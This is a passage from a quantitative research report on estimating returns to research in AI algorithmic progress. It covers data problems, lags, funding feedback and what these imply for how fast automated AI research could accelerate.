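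The estimates of labour are also weak. METR's correction factor has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, though an error that affects all records equally would change θ but not β. An error that changed over time would matter much more. If the hours behind each 1% improvement doubled as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, and the AI model's estimates did not reflect the increase, then β and r are both 1. This is possible, because most of the contributors' time went into failed ideas that leave little trace in the code. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work, while the AI model's estimate was about 7. Another contributor put background thinking and discussion at about 500 hours over the year, which the estimates for individual records exclude.

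Timing errors are small in absolute terms but large compared with the latest improvements. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the next contestant could only get 86.74 when rerunning the record code. The contestant's new code took 86.22 seconds, 0.52 faster than the rerun, so the organisers subtracted 0.52 from the old record and entered 85.58. The 0.64-second gap between the official and reproduced times was larger than the improvement.

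Each official time is the previous one minus a newly measured difference. Errors therefore accumulate in the level, but an error in the current level no longer distorts the next growth rate, which leaves only the downward bias in β. Selection adds another error, because an attempt is more likely to set a record when its measured time happens to be too low. METR found that two older AI models seemed to make progress on the speedrun, but the gains vanished when it timed their final programs again.

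It is also uncertain how far the results apply to larger models. Gundlach infers a 6.77-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2023 from the speedrun, but only a 2.85-fold gain from separate experiments. Gundlach suggests that contestants have partly tuned their methods to the benchmark.

Automated research could at least solve the problem of recording labour, since computers can log every attempt. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. They worked on a version of the contest scored by training steps, which avoids timing errors. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. Research input is much better documented here than in the main contest, but a gain of 2% is too small to show whether progress was becoming harder.

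## Telling duplication apart from ideas getting harder to find

Duplication and fishing-out both reduce what extra research achieves, but duplication does so as soon as researchers are added, while fishing-out does so later, after the larger workforce has used up some of the easier ideas. An analyst could separate the two by comparing how progress responds to a sudden change in research input at first and over the following years. Few records contain such changes, because efficiency and research input usually rise together.

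### Why steady growth hides λ and β

Suppose ln A and ln I both rise in straight lines, so that ln A = a + g_A · t and ln I = b + g_I · t. The law of motion in logarithms becomes

ln g_A = (ln θ − β · a + λ · b) + (λ · g_I − β · g_A) · t

The left-hand side is constant, so the coefficient on t must be zero, which sets λ/β equal to g_A/g_I. The only other condition is that the first bracket equals ln g_A, and θ can be chosen to satisfy it. An analyst can therefore pick any λ, set β to λ · g_I/g_A, adjust θ, and reproduce the record exactly.

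Real series wander around their trends, and these departures contain the only information about the separate exponents. Since λ = rβ, another way to write the law is

ln(growth of A) = ln θ − β · (ln A − r · ln I)

The bracket measures how far efficiency is above the level that research input supports in the long run. β determines how much growth slows when this gap widens. If the gap never changes, the data contain no information about β, and therefore none about λ.

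When the growth rate drifts, the choice of λ also affects r, but only slightly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that Bloom and colleagues' β for the US economy falls from 3.1 to 2.4 if λ is 0.75 instead of 1. With both changes, r falls from 0.32 to 0.31.

### The effective-sample rule

Let ρ be the correlation between ln A and ln I. An analyst who uses ln A to predict ln I can account for a share ρ² of its variance. The remaining share, 1 − ρ², is movement in research input that efficiency does not mirror, and only this part helps to separate λ from β. In a regression with n observations and noise of variance σ²,

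variance of the λ estimate = σ² / [n · (1 − ρ²) · var(ln I)]

If the two series were uncorrelated, the denominator would be n · var(ln I). So n correlated observations are only as informative about λ and β as n(1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones. Erdil and colleagues offer n(1 − ρ²) as a rule of thumb for the effective sample size.

The rule does not apply to r. When ln A and ln I rise together, the errors in the estimates of λ and β also have a correlation of ρ. An analyst who overestimates one exponent will usually overestimate the other, so the errors largely cancel in the ratio r.

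For US productivity and Bloom and colleagues' count of researchers, the correlation ρ is 0.974, so 1 − ρ² is 0.051. The 67 yearly values therefore contain about as much information about the separate exponents as 3 independent observations would. The standard errors are 4.4 times as large as they would be without the correlation. Matching the information in 30 independent observations would take nearly 600 years of similar data.

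Quarterly figures would not solve the problem. They would give four times as many observations, but if shocks are independent across quarters, annualised quarterly growth also has four times the variance of annual growth.

AI data could be even less informative, because five years of quarterly readings with a ρ of 0.99 would have an effective sample size of 0.4. The Stockfish estimates are more precise because the correlation between testing and efficiency was much weaker than the one in the US data.

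In fields with a single growth rate, the separate estimates of λ and β come mostly from the prior. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.05 for β. The top of each interval is about 20 times the bottom, compared with 3 times for r. Ho and Whitfill likewise accept that they cannot estimate the exponents well, and hope that their estimates of the overall returns are more reliable.

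### Re-estimating returns for the US economy

Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the ratio estimator gives an r of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues used the 66 yearly changes in this period to estimate λ and β together by maximum likelihood, assuming normally distributed noise.

The best fit has a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82), which makes r 0.245. The ranges within two standard errors are 0.4 to 10.4 for β and −0.3 to 3.0 for λ. λ was negative in 6 of the 100 simulated refits, which would mean that extra research slows progress. In the refits with a positive λ, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of only 0.056.

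Erdil and colleagues then tested whether λ could be 0. A likelihood ratio test gave a p-value of 0.13, and the simulated refits suggested about 0.06, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all.

This does not show that λ is 0. With a standard error of 0.82, a test at the 5% level would detect a true λ of 1 only about 23% of the time. The best estimate is also closer to 1 than to 0.

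The result does change how much of Bloom and colleagues' conclusion comes from the data. Growth per researcher fell whatever the value of λ, because the number of researchers multiplied while growth did not speed up. An analyst who interprets the fall as fishing-out has to assume that the extra researchers contributed something. If λ were 0, growth per researcher would fall only because there were more researchers. Each cut of 0.25 in λ lowers β by about 0.7, so β would be about 0.3 instead of the 3.1 estimated with λ = 1. Erdil and colleagues regard both r and the finding that ideas get harder to find as reliable for a reader who already believes that λ is close to 1.

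They apply the same criticism to the study's other cases. Moore's law is a clear example, since chip density grew at a nearly constant rate while research input rose 18-fold. It is still reasonable to assume that researchers mattered, because companies probably would not have paid for so many if fewer could have achieved the same progress. But that argument relies on companies' behaviour, and the two growth rates provide no further support for it.

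### What the split means for the speed of acceleration

METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, identifies the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the feedback loop. Part of that effect depends on λ.

For a given r, λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r), so the strength of the acceleration is proportional to λ. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, λ is 1.40, r is 1.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. If λ were 0.40 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 93% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would take about four and a half years instead of 17 months.

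The slower path also requires efficiency to double about 30 times, a 900-million-fold gain, and software may well reach its limits first. A low λ could therefore prevent feedback from producing a tenfold speed-up, even though r starts above 1.

When r is below 1, a low λ makes the slowdown gentler. With an r of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before if λ is 1, but only 7% longer if λ is 0.4.

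λ also determines how much progress speeds up at the moment of automation, before any feedback. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. They assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. A thousandfold larger workforce would make progress 16 times as fast with a λ of 0.4 and 4 times as fast with a λ of 0.2, if nothing else held it back. Their 17-month forecast leaves out this jump, since it starts from the current rate of progress.

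### Sudden changes in research input

Analysts can use a surge in research to estimate λ and β separately if they measure its effects soon enough. In the field described earlier, efficiency doubles every year and research input doubles every two years. If research input suddenly doubles and then resumes its old growth rate, progress immediately becomes twice as fast with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, but 1.41 times as fast with a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.25.

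The larger initial gain also fades faster because β is higher. After two years, progress under the first pair is 1.33 times as fast as before the surge, compared with 1.26 times under the second. After three years, it is about 1.21 times as fast under both. In the long run, growth returns to its old rate under both pairs, and efficiency is four times as high as it would have been without the surge.

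Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the first two years. A yearly series would contain only two observations from that period, and ordinary noise could hide the difference between them. A sudden cut in research would be as informative as a surge, provided neither happened because people expected progress to change.

### Comparing fields, countries and teams

A panel follows several fields or countries over the same years. Analysts usually assume that they share λ and β, while each has its own θ. A panel provides more observations, but if every field or country grows steadily, each one satisfies g_A = r · g_I. Comparing them then improves the estimate of r but doesn't separate λ from β.

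Such a comparison can still provide evidence against a λ of 0. If λ were 0, fields with faster-growing research would progress no faster than others. Across the four areas of software for which Erdil and colleagues give growth rates, each additional log point of growth in the number of authors is associated with about 1.28 more log points of growth in efficiency. But four fields are weak evidence, and rapid progress may have attracted the authors. The fields' separate ratios also range from 1.45 to 4.17, so it is doubtful that the fields share the same exponents.

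A panel can separate the exponents only if it includes fields whose research input surged or stalled at different times. Comparing a field that had a surge with other fields in the same year would remove influences common to all of them, such as cheaper hardware.

Countries differ more in the timing of their research spending, but they use one another's ideas. A small country can progress quickly with few researchers by adopting foreign technology. If a study attributes that country's productivity to domestic research alone, its estimates of λ and β will partly reflect how fast ideas spread between countries.

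Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used individual AI systems as observations: 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They collected each model's compute costs and performance, and inferred each team's skills from its members' publication records. Teams working at the same time can build on much the same published ideas while having different amounts of labour and compute, which removes much of the correlation between A and I.

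Comparing teams measures the returns to one team's resources, whereas λ describes a whole field. If two teams independently make the same discovery, both look productive, but the field gains only one discovery. An estimate of λ from team data therefore misses duplication between teams and tends to be too high.

### Cointegration

Economists often use cointegration methods for series that rise over time. Two series are cointegrated if each can drift indefinitely but some combination of them keeps returning to a stable level. Under the law of motion, that combination is the gap, ln A − r · ln I. When efficiency is high relative to research input, growth slows until the gap returns to its stable level.

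The analyst first estimates r from the long-run relationship between the series, then β from how growth responds to the gap. The estimate of r can be very precise, because its error shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the series rather than its square root. The estimate of β has the same problem as before, because the variance of the gap is only about 1 − ρ² times the variance of ln A, which makes the effective sample n(1 − ρ²).

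Two unrelated series can also appear cointegrated if both follow a steady upward trend. Including a separate time trend guards against this, but it removes the shared growth that made the estimate of r precise.

AI data have an advantage here because faster growth makes departures from the steady growth rate fade sooner. Near balanced growth, a small departure has a half-life of ln 2/(β · g_A) years. With the US estimates this is about 9 years, so the 66-year record covers only about seven half-lives. If AI efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, the half-life is about 0.6 years with a β of 1 and 2.1 years with a β of 0.3. A decade of frequent, accurate AI data could therefore cover as many half-lives as the US record or more, provided that research input varied enough to cause departures from steady growth.

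### Borrowing λ from other research

An analyst who can't estimate λ can take it from studies of other kinds of research and use the AI data only to estimate r. Bloom and colleagues' alternative value of 0.75 is one candidate. Besiroglu and colleagues use 0.4 for labour in their growth model, together with a β of 0.5, which they describe as consistent with their survey of existing estimates.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest lower values for both exponents. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, found an average λ of about 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and if journals prefer large effects, the true average is lower. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by labour or used instrumental variables, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries.

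Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, examined how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge, which corresponds to φ, or 1 − β. The average was slightly below 1, so β is positive but small. In the working-paper version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), the confidence interval extended above 1, so a β of 0 or less was also possible.

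Calculating r from the two averages does not give a usable estimate. With a λ of 0.2, r is 1 if φ is 0.80, 2 if φ is 0.90 and 4 if φ is 0.95, and all three values of φ could reasonably count as close to 1. The average φ was also lower in studies that used regional data or measured existing knowledge by something other than the stock of patents.

λ is easier to borrow than β because it does not depend on the unit of progress. The table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling time at 4.5 months, and compares the values of λ. It leaves out the jump at the moment of automation.

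| λ | Origin | β | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Chan and colleagues' average | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | Bloom and colleagues' main assumption | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.75 | Bloom and colleagues' alternative | 0.54 | 87% | 30 months |
| 0.40 | Besiroglu and colleagues' growth model | 0.29 | 93% | 54 months |
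| 0.20 | Sequeira and Neves' average | 0.14 | 96% | 107 months |

There are three reasons to expect λ to be above 0.2 for automated AI research. Competing firms and countries repeat each other's work because they keep it secret, while AI researchers inside one company could share their results. Falling ability among new recruits also lowers historical estimates of λ, but it would not affect copies of an AI system. Finally, errors in measuring research input tend to bias estimates of λ towards zero.

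There are also reasons to expect a lower value of λ. Today's AI systems tend to make the same mistakes and produce similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a growing AI workforce would divide up the easiest tasks first, so that λ would fall as the workforce grew. A value measured on small teams would then be too high for very large ones.

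Chan and colleagues expect that progress would slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. It would fall to 10% of its current speed if λ is 1, to 40% if λ is 0.4, and to 63% if λ is 0.2. Their expectation fits a λ of 0.4 or more better than one of 0.2, but it is a judgement about something nobody has observed. Ho and Whitfill regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic. Excluding such values removes only the top row of the table, and the times to a tenfold speed-up in the other rows still range from about two to nine years.

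## Time lags and unsteady growth

Analysts usually compare software progress with research done in the same years. After research has sped up, this comparison makes r look too low for two reasons, which need different corrections. The first is delay, the time an idea takes to show up in measured efficiency. The second is slow adjustment, meaning that when research input starts to grow faster, the rate of progress takes years to catch up, even if every idea takes effect at once.

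### From an idea to a benchmark score

Researchers first test an idea in small experiments. A developer then has to include it in a large training run, which can take three months or more, followed by post-training and safety testing. Outside evaluators can usually score the model only after its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the ideas behind its pretraining were at least seven months old when outsiders could first measure their effect.

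Ideas take longer to reach other companies. In March 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model whose results showed that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. Meta applied this finding in LLaMA, released 11 months later. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and 20 months later OpenAI announced GPT-2, which used it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread faster. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

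These examples suggest delays of a few months to two years after publication or first release, though the original research began earlier. They are all successes that are easy to trace, and nobody appears to have measured the typical delay across a large sample of AI ideas.

### When a fixed delay matters

If research takes L years to affect measured efficiency, the law of motion becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I(t − L)^λ

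When input grows at a constant rate g_I, input L years ago was today's input multiplied by e^(−g_I·L). This factor is constant, so it can be absorbed into θ, and the ratio estimator still gives the correct r however long the delay.

The delay distorts estimates of r when input growth changes. Suppose the true r is 1, the delay is one year, and progress otherwise adjusts immediately. Research input grows by 0.46 log points in the first year, 0.66 in the second and 0.86 in the third. Efficiency then grows by 0.66 log points in the third year, and dividing that by the same year's input growth gives an estimated r of 0.77. If input growth had instead fallen from 0.86 to 0.66 to 0.46, the same calculation would give 1.43.

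A shrinking delay also distorts the ratio, even when input growth is constant. If companies cut the time from research to release from 12 months to 6 over two years, outsiders see two and a half years of progress in two years. Measured growth and the estimate of r are both 25% too high during that period.

### The lags economists find

Economists find much longer delays in other kinds of research. *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth* (Adams, 1990) compared academic research with US productivity between 1949 and 1983 and found a lag of roughly 20 years. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures a shorter step, the time until other researchers use a scientific result. The most common lag for science is about 3 years between universities and firms and 3.3 years between firms. For technology, it is 4.8 years.

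The longest lags are in agriculture, where scientists need years to breed a new crop variety and farmers need more years to adopt it. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, describe two standard models, in which research affects farm productivity over 35 years and 50 years. In both, research has no effect at first, then its effect rises to a peak and declines as pests evolve or newer methods replace it. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, tested several models on long-run US data and preferred the 50-year one.

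Alston and Pardey report that 88% of 1,464 estimates of the rate of return to industrial research allowed no time between spending and its first effect. They also criticize Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity on the same grounds.

This criticism applies less to r than to research productivity. A long delay means today's growth came from a smaller, earlier workforce, so growth per researcher is higher than Bloom and colleagues calculate. But the delay doesn't change r if the workforce grew at a constant rate. Alston and Pardey rebuilt the series and found that its growth had slowed over time, in which case the delay would make the estimate of r too high.

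Lags of several decades are unlikely for research inside AI companies, which can put a new training method into their next model. They are more plausible for the academic work that companies build on. For example, the LSTM, a neural network design widely used for language modelling before the Transformer, dates from 1997.

### Slow adjustment after research speeds up

Even without any delay, the ratio estimator fails when the rate of progress is changing. Differentiating the logarithmic form of the law of motion with respect to time gives the adjustment equation, in which g_A is the growth rate of efficiency at a given moment:

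d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_I − β · g_A

If input growth jumps, λ · g_I rises at once but β · g_A does not. Progress therefore accelerates until β · g_A catches up with λ · g_I, at which point g_A/g_I equals r again.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true r is 1. Research input and efficiency have both grown by 0.20 log points a year for a long time. Input growth then jumps to 0.86 and stays there. Efficiency is still growing at 0.20 just after the jump, so the ratio is 0.20/0.86, or 0.23. The adjustment equation has an exact solution in this case:

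g_A/g_I = 1 / (1 + 3.3 · e^(−0.43t))

The 3.3 comes from the size of the jump (0.86/0.20 − 1), and the 0.43 is λ · g_I. Three years after the jump, efficiency is growing at 0.45 log points a year and the ratio has risen to 0.52. The ratio reaches 0.9 after almost eight years.

Using the average growth rate for the whole period makes the error larger still. Efficiency grows by 0.96 log points over the first three years, or 0.32 a year, and dividing 0.32 by 0.86 gives an r of 0.37.

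The speed of adjustment depends on λ. The table shows the ratio after the same jump for three values of λ, with β equal to λ so that the true r is always 1.

| Years since the jump | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

This agrees with a general result from Erdil and colleagues, who show that the ratio is accurate for any continuous, rising series of inputs if λ is large enough, but can mislead when λ is small.

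Rearranging the adjustment equation gives the size of the error:

r = g_A/g_I + [d(ln g_A)/dt] / (β · g_I)

The ratio is too low when progress is accelerating and too high when it is slowing down, as the fitted model implies for Stockfish.

The effects of delay and slow adjustment can combine. If research in the worked example also took a year to have any effect, the ratio after three years would be 0.42 instead of 0.52.

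### Whether AI progress has been steady

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same equation in different notation. They consider the ratio a reasonable benchmark because algorithmic progress has been steady, though they do not expect this to last if AI systems start to speed up research. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for steady progress is weak.

Growth in training efficiency looks smooth partly because analysts average it over many years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that language-model training became about 3,360 times as efficient over roughly a decade, measured at 2023 compute levels. On a log scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of this gain, and most of the rest came from the better balance between model size and training text that Chinchilla introduced. Efficiency grew by an average of 0.81 log points a year over ten years, or 0.23 without the switch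 to Transformers. Research input grew by 0.86 log points a year, so the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 0.94 with the switch and 0.26 without it.

More recently, AI capabilities have improved faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also finds that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

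Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this is a real change in the trend. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts later results from earlier ones. On the capabilities index, time horizons and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

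More frequent releases could make progress appear to accelerate when it hadn't, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated between releases, and the main conclusions held. But several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the two lines, so it is unclear from the data how fast progress is now speeding up.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. On the fourth, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Its results cover only about a year of models before the change, so a moderate acceleration would be hard to detect.

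Capability scores also rise with training compute and with the compute a model uses to answer. If growth in training compute added 4 points a year to the index both before and after April 2024, the rest of the annual gain would have risen from 4 points to 11, so software progress could have sped up by much more than 90%. But much of the increase could instead come from letting models reason for longer, in which case training efficiency may have sped up by less.

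If software growth did rise by 90% over two years, ln g_A grew by 0.32 a year. With research input growing at 0.86 a year, the correction formula adds 0.37 to r if β is 1 and 0.75 if β is 0.5. An uncorrected estimate of 1.28 would become 1.65 or 2.03. This correction is valid only if progress was catching up with earlier growth in research. It would be too large if the acceleration came from a one-off discovery, or if AI systems helped with research and the input series omits that help.

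The shape of the acceleration could help distinguish these explanations. In the model, a jump in input growth makes progress speed up gradually, as in the worked example. Epoch AI has found, however, that the best score on the index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A sudden break followed by a steady trend looks more like the arrival of a new method than gradual adjustment, though it could also come from a sudden increase in the level of research input.

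Research input may now be growing less steadily as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this out of their calculation, partly because their figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024. Combining the latest input growth with the older efficiency figure would give an r that is too low.

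### Lagged inputs

The simplest correction for delay is to compare each year's progress with research input from L years earlier. This shortens the series unless the analyst has L extra years of input data. For example, without that extra data, a one-year lag removes 4 of the 20 readings in five years of quarterly data.

The data may not show which lag is right. If research input grows steadily, the series lagged one year has the same shape as the series lagged two years, so both fit equally well. In *Research Lags Revisited*, Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) quote the economist Zvi Griliches's advice to assume the shape of the lag from prior knowledge and not to expect to answer "such fine questions" from the data. They warn that untested assumptions about the lag can have a large effect on the results.

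Lagging the input does not correct for slow adjustment. In the worked example with a one-year delay, input growth is 0.86 both two and three years after the jump, so the ratio in the third year is 0.42 whether or not the input is lagged.

### Cumulative research stocks

Another approach replaces current research with a stock built up over many years. In the most common version, the perpetual inventory method, an analyst adds each year's research R to the existing stock K after writing off a fraction δ:

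K_t = (1 − δ) · K_(t−1) + R_(t−L)

A distributed-lag model is more flexible because it gives research from each past year its own weight, so the effect can rise slowly before it fades. The weighted sum is the research stock, and productivity is proportional to this stock raised to some power. If research grows at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so this power is the returns parameter r. Wang and colleagues estimate it at 0.21 for US agriculture. Their stock covers public research, so the figure is not directly comparable with an r for all research.

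Depreciating old research makes sense in farming, where new pests can defeat a resistant crop. In a model with depreciation, constant research spending eventually only maintains productivity. In AI, a training method that reaches a certain score with a given amount of compute will still do so ten years later, although programmers may have to rewrite its code for new chips. A depreciation rate borrowed from other industries, often 15% a year, would therefore be hard to justify for AI.

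Without depreciation, the law of motion is itself a stock model in which A^β is proportional to the sum of all past I^λ. A stock built with the right λ therefore removes the error from slow adjustment. In the worked example, three years after the jump, this stock grows by 0.225 log points a year and efficiency grows exactly twice as fast. The ratio of these growth rates gives 1/β = 2, and multiplying by λ = 0.5 gives the true r of 1.

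Errors in building the stock can undo this improvement. If the analyst wrongly assumes that λ is 1, the estimate of r is 0.66. If the analyst also starts the stock from zero at the time of the jump, because no earlier records exist, the estimate falls to 0.48, which is worse than the simple ratio of 0.52. To explain farm productivity between 1949 and 2002, Alston and colleagues used spending records going back to 1890. Most of the research that a ten-year-old AI company builds on was done at universities and other companies, where it is harder to measure.

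### Estimating r while growth is changing

An analyst can also solve the law of motion directly, without assuming steady growth. Erdil and colleagues give a formula that needs efficiency at three dates, research input throughout, and a known λ. If A₀, A₁ and A₂ are the three readings, then

[(A₂/A₀)^β − 1] / [(A₁/A₀)^β − 1] = (total of I^λ from date 0 to date 2) / (total of I^λ from date 0 to date 1)

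The only unknown is β. In the worked example, efficiency is 1 at the time of the jump, 1.47 after a year and a half and 2.60 after three years. With λ set to 0.5, the formula gives a β of 0.5 and an r of 1.

The estimate of r, however, is very sensitive to the assumed λ. It is 0.55 if λ is 1 and about 1.7 if λ is 0.4. An analyst can estimate r without knowing λ on a balanced growth path, but not when growth is changing.

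Measurement error matters just as much. If the middle reading is 5% too high, the estimate of r falls from 1 to about 0.53, and if it is 5% too low, the estimate rises above 20. More readings would reduce this sensitivity, and changes in input growth would help estimate λ from the data. To use either, the analyst would need a frequent, accurate series that begins before research sped up.

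## Reverse causality between progress and investment

The calculations so far assume that research input affects progress but does not depend on it. In AI, progress also affects research input, an effect economists call reverse causality. A better model attracts customers and investors, and the company spends their money on more researchers and compute.

### A second equation for funding

The simplest way to include this response is to add a funding rule to the law of motion:

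(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

I = κ · A^γ

The constant κ sets the scale, and γ measures how strongly funding responds to progress. When efficiency doubles, research input doubles if γ is 1 and rises by 41% if γ is 0.5.

Under the funding rule, g_I = γ · g_A, and so

g_A/g_I = 1/γ

This is true at every moment, whatever the values of λ and β. The ratio estimator's result depends only on how investors behave. If γ is 0.5, the estimator returns 2 whether the true r is 0.5, 1 or 5, and even if extra research has no effect. Cunningham and colleagues would also get their r of 1 if investors raised budgets in proportion to efficiency.

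Putting the funding rule into the law of motion shows when 1/γ happens to equal r:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · κ^λ · A^(λγ−β)

Growth is constant only if γ equals β/λ, in which case 1/γ equals r. If γ is larger, progress accelerates and the ratio underestimates r, while if γ is smaller, progress slows and the ratio overestimates it. An analyst could notice the changing growth rate, but the change may be hard to see in a short record. For example, if λ, β and γ are all 0.5, growth falls by only 16% each time efficiency doubles, yet the ratio estimator returns 2 when r is actually 1.

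Research input also grows for reasons unrelated to progress in the field, such as cheaper chips. If these add n log points a year, then g_I = γ · g_A + n. As long as r · γ is below 1, the field approaches balanced growth, with

g_I = n/(1 − r · γ) and g_A = r · g_I

Reverse causality does not bias the ratio estimator once growth rates are steady. Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.5 and n is 0.43. Efficiency and research input both end up growing by 0.86 log points a year, so their ratio is 1, which equals r, even though half of the growth in input is a response to progress.

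If r · γ is above 1, growth never settles at a constant rate. Funding alone makes progress accelerate, without any automation of research, and the ratio drifts towards 1/γ. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in one version of their model and expect it to work more slowly than feedback through software. Economic feedback also requires companies to keep buying hardware, so this acceleration is not evidence for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

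### Promising periods and difficult ones

Regression estimates of λ and β face a different problem, which can arise even when growth is steady on average. Let u measure how promising a field is in a given period. It raises the logarithm of the growth rate, but the analyst cannot observe it. Suppose research input follows

ln I = constant + γ · ln A + h · u + v

Here h measures how much input responds to promise, and v is all other variation in input, such as a change caused by a new tax law. If h is positive, researchers enter the field when discoveries are coming easily, so the regression's estimate of their effect includes progress that would have happened anyway.

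When promise is independent from one period to the next, the error in the estimate of λ is

b = h · var(u) / [h² · var(u) + var(v)]

The estimate of β is off by γ · b, which gives

estimated r = (λ + b)/(β + γ · b)

If promise attracts researchers, b is positive and both exponents are overestimated. The estimate of r then lies between the true value and 1/γ. It is too high if funding responds weakly to efficiency and too low if funding responds strongly.

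Research effort can also rise when progress becomes harder. If chip companies add staff whenever they risk missing the next doubling of density, the hardest periods have the most researchers and h is negative. Research then looks less effective than it is, so the estimates of λ and β are too low, and the estimate of r usually moves away from 1/γ.

The table gives an example in which γ is 0.5, u and v vary equally, and h is 0.5 or −0.5.

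| | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Estimate if promise attracts researchers | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| Estimate if difficulty attracts researchers | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

For any value of h, the error in λ is at most half the ratio of the standard deviation of u to that of v. In the example, this limit is 0.5. The limit is less useful for AI companies because they all respond to much the same news. Little of the variation in their research input is unrelated to the field's prospects, so v is small and the error could be large.

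A further error arises when a field stays promising for years. By then the field is already efficient but still improving quickly, so fishing-out looks weaker than it is, and the estimate of r tends to be too high.

Comparing progress with research input from earlier years does not remove these errors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with current revenue. Expected progress can therefore attract funding before the progress occurs.

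### How funding has followed AI progress

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 that the figures cover, it was growing at an annualised 8-fold rate. Todd notes that higher revenue also means more money for compute.

If research budgets had grown at the same rate as this revenue while efficiency tripled every year, the ratio estimator would return 0.94 for 2024, 0.71 for 2025 and 0.53 for 2026. Research would appear to be getting less productive, although the only change was in how much customers paid.

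Some of the acceleration in revenue comes from adding the companies together. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases. Customers may be moving to the company that progresses fastest, which would itself be an example of funding responding to progress.

The inputs have also grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. One would expect such growth if money follows progress, but these figures do not measure γ. Revenue also rises when businesses find new uses for existing models, and investors may be responding to forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

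Funding also takes time to become research input. In a post on the efficiency of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI writes that demand for models is growing faster than the capacity to run them. A company in that position can raise funds immediately but has to wait for chips and data centres.

### AI systems as part of the research input

The funding response depends on decisions by investors and managers, but when AI systems do some of the research themselves, better software raises research input directly. In an example from the post on GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to the software that runs OpenAI's models. These improvements count towards efficiency, but no headcount includes the model's labour.

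Suppose AI labour has a weight of s in total research input and grows in proportion to A, while all other inputs grow at a rate g_H. On balanced growth, g_A = r · [(1 − s) · g_H + s · g_A]. An analyst who leaves out the AI labour calculates

g_A/g_H = r · (1 − s)/(1 − r · s)

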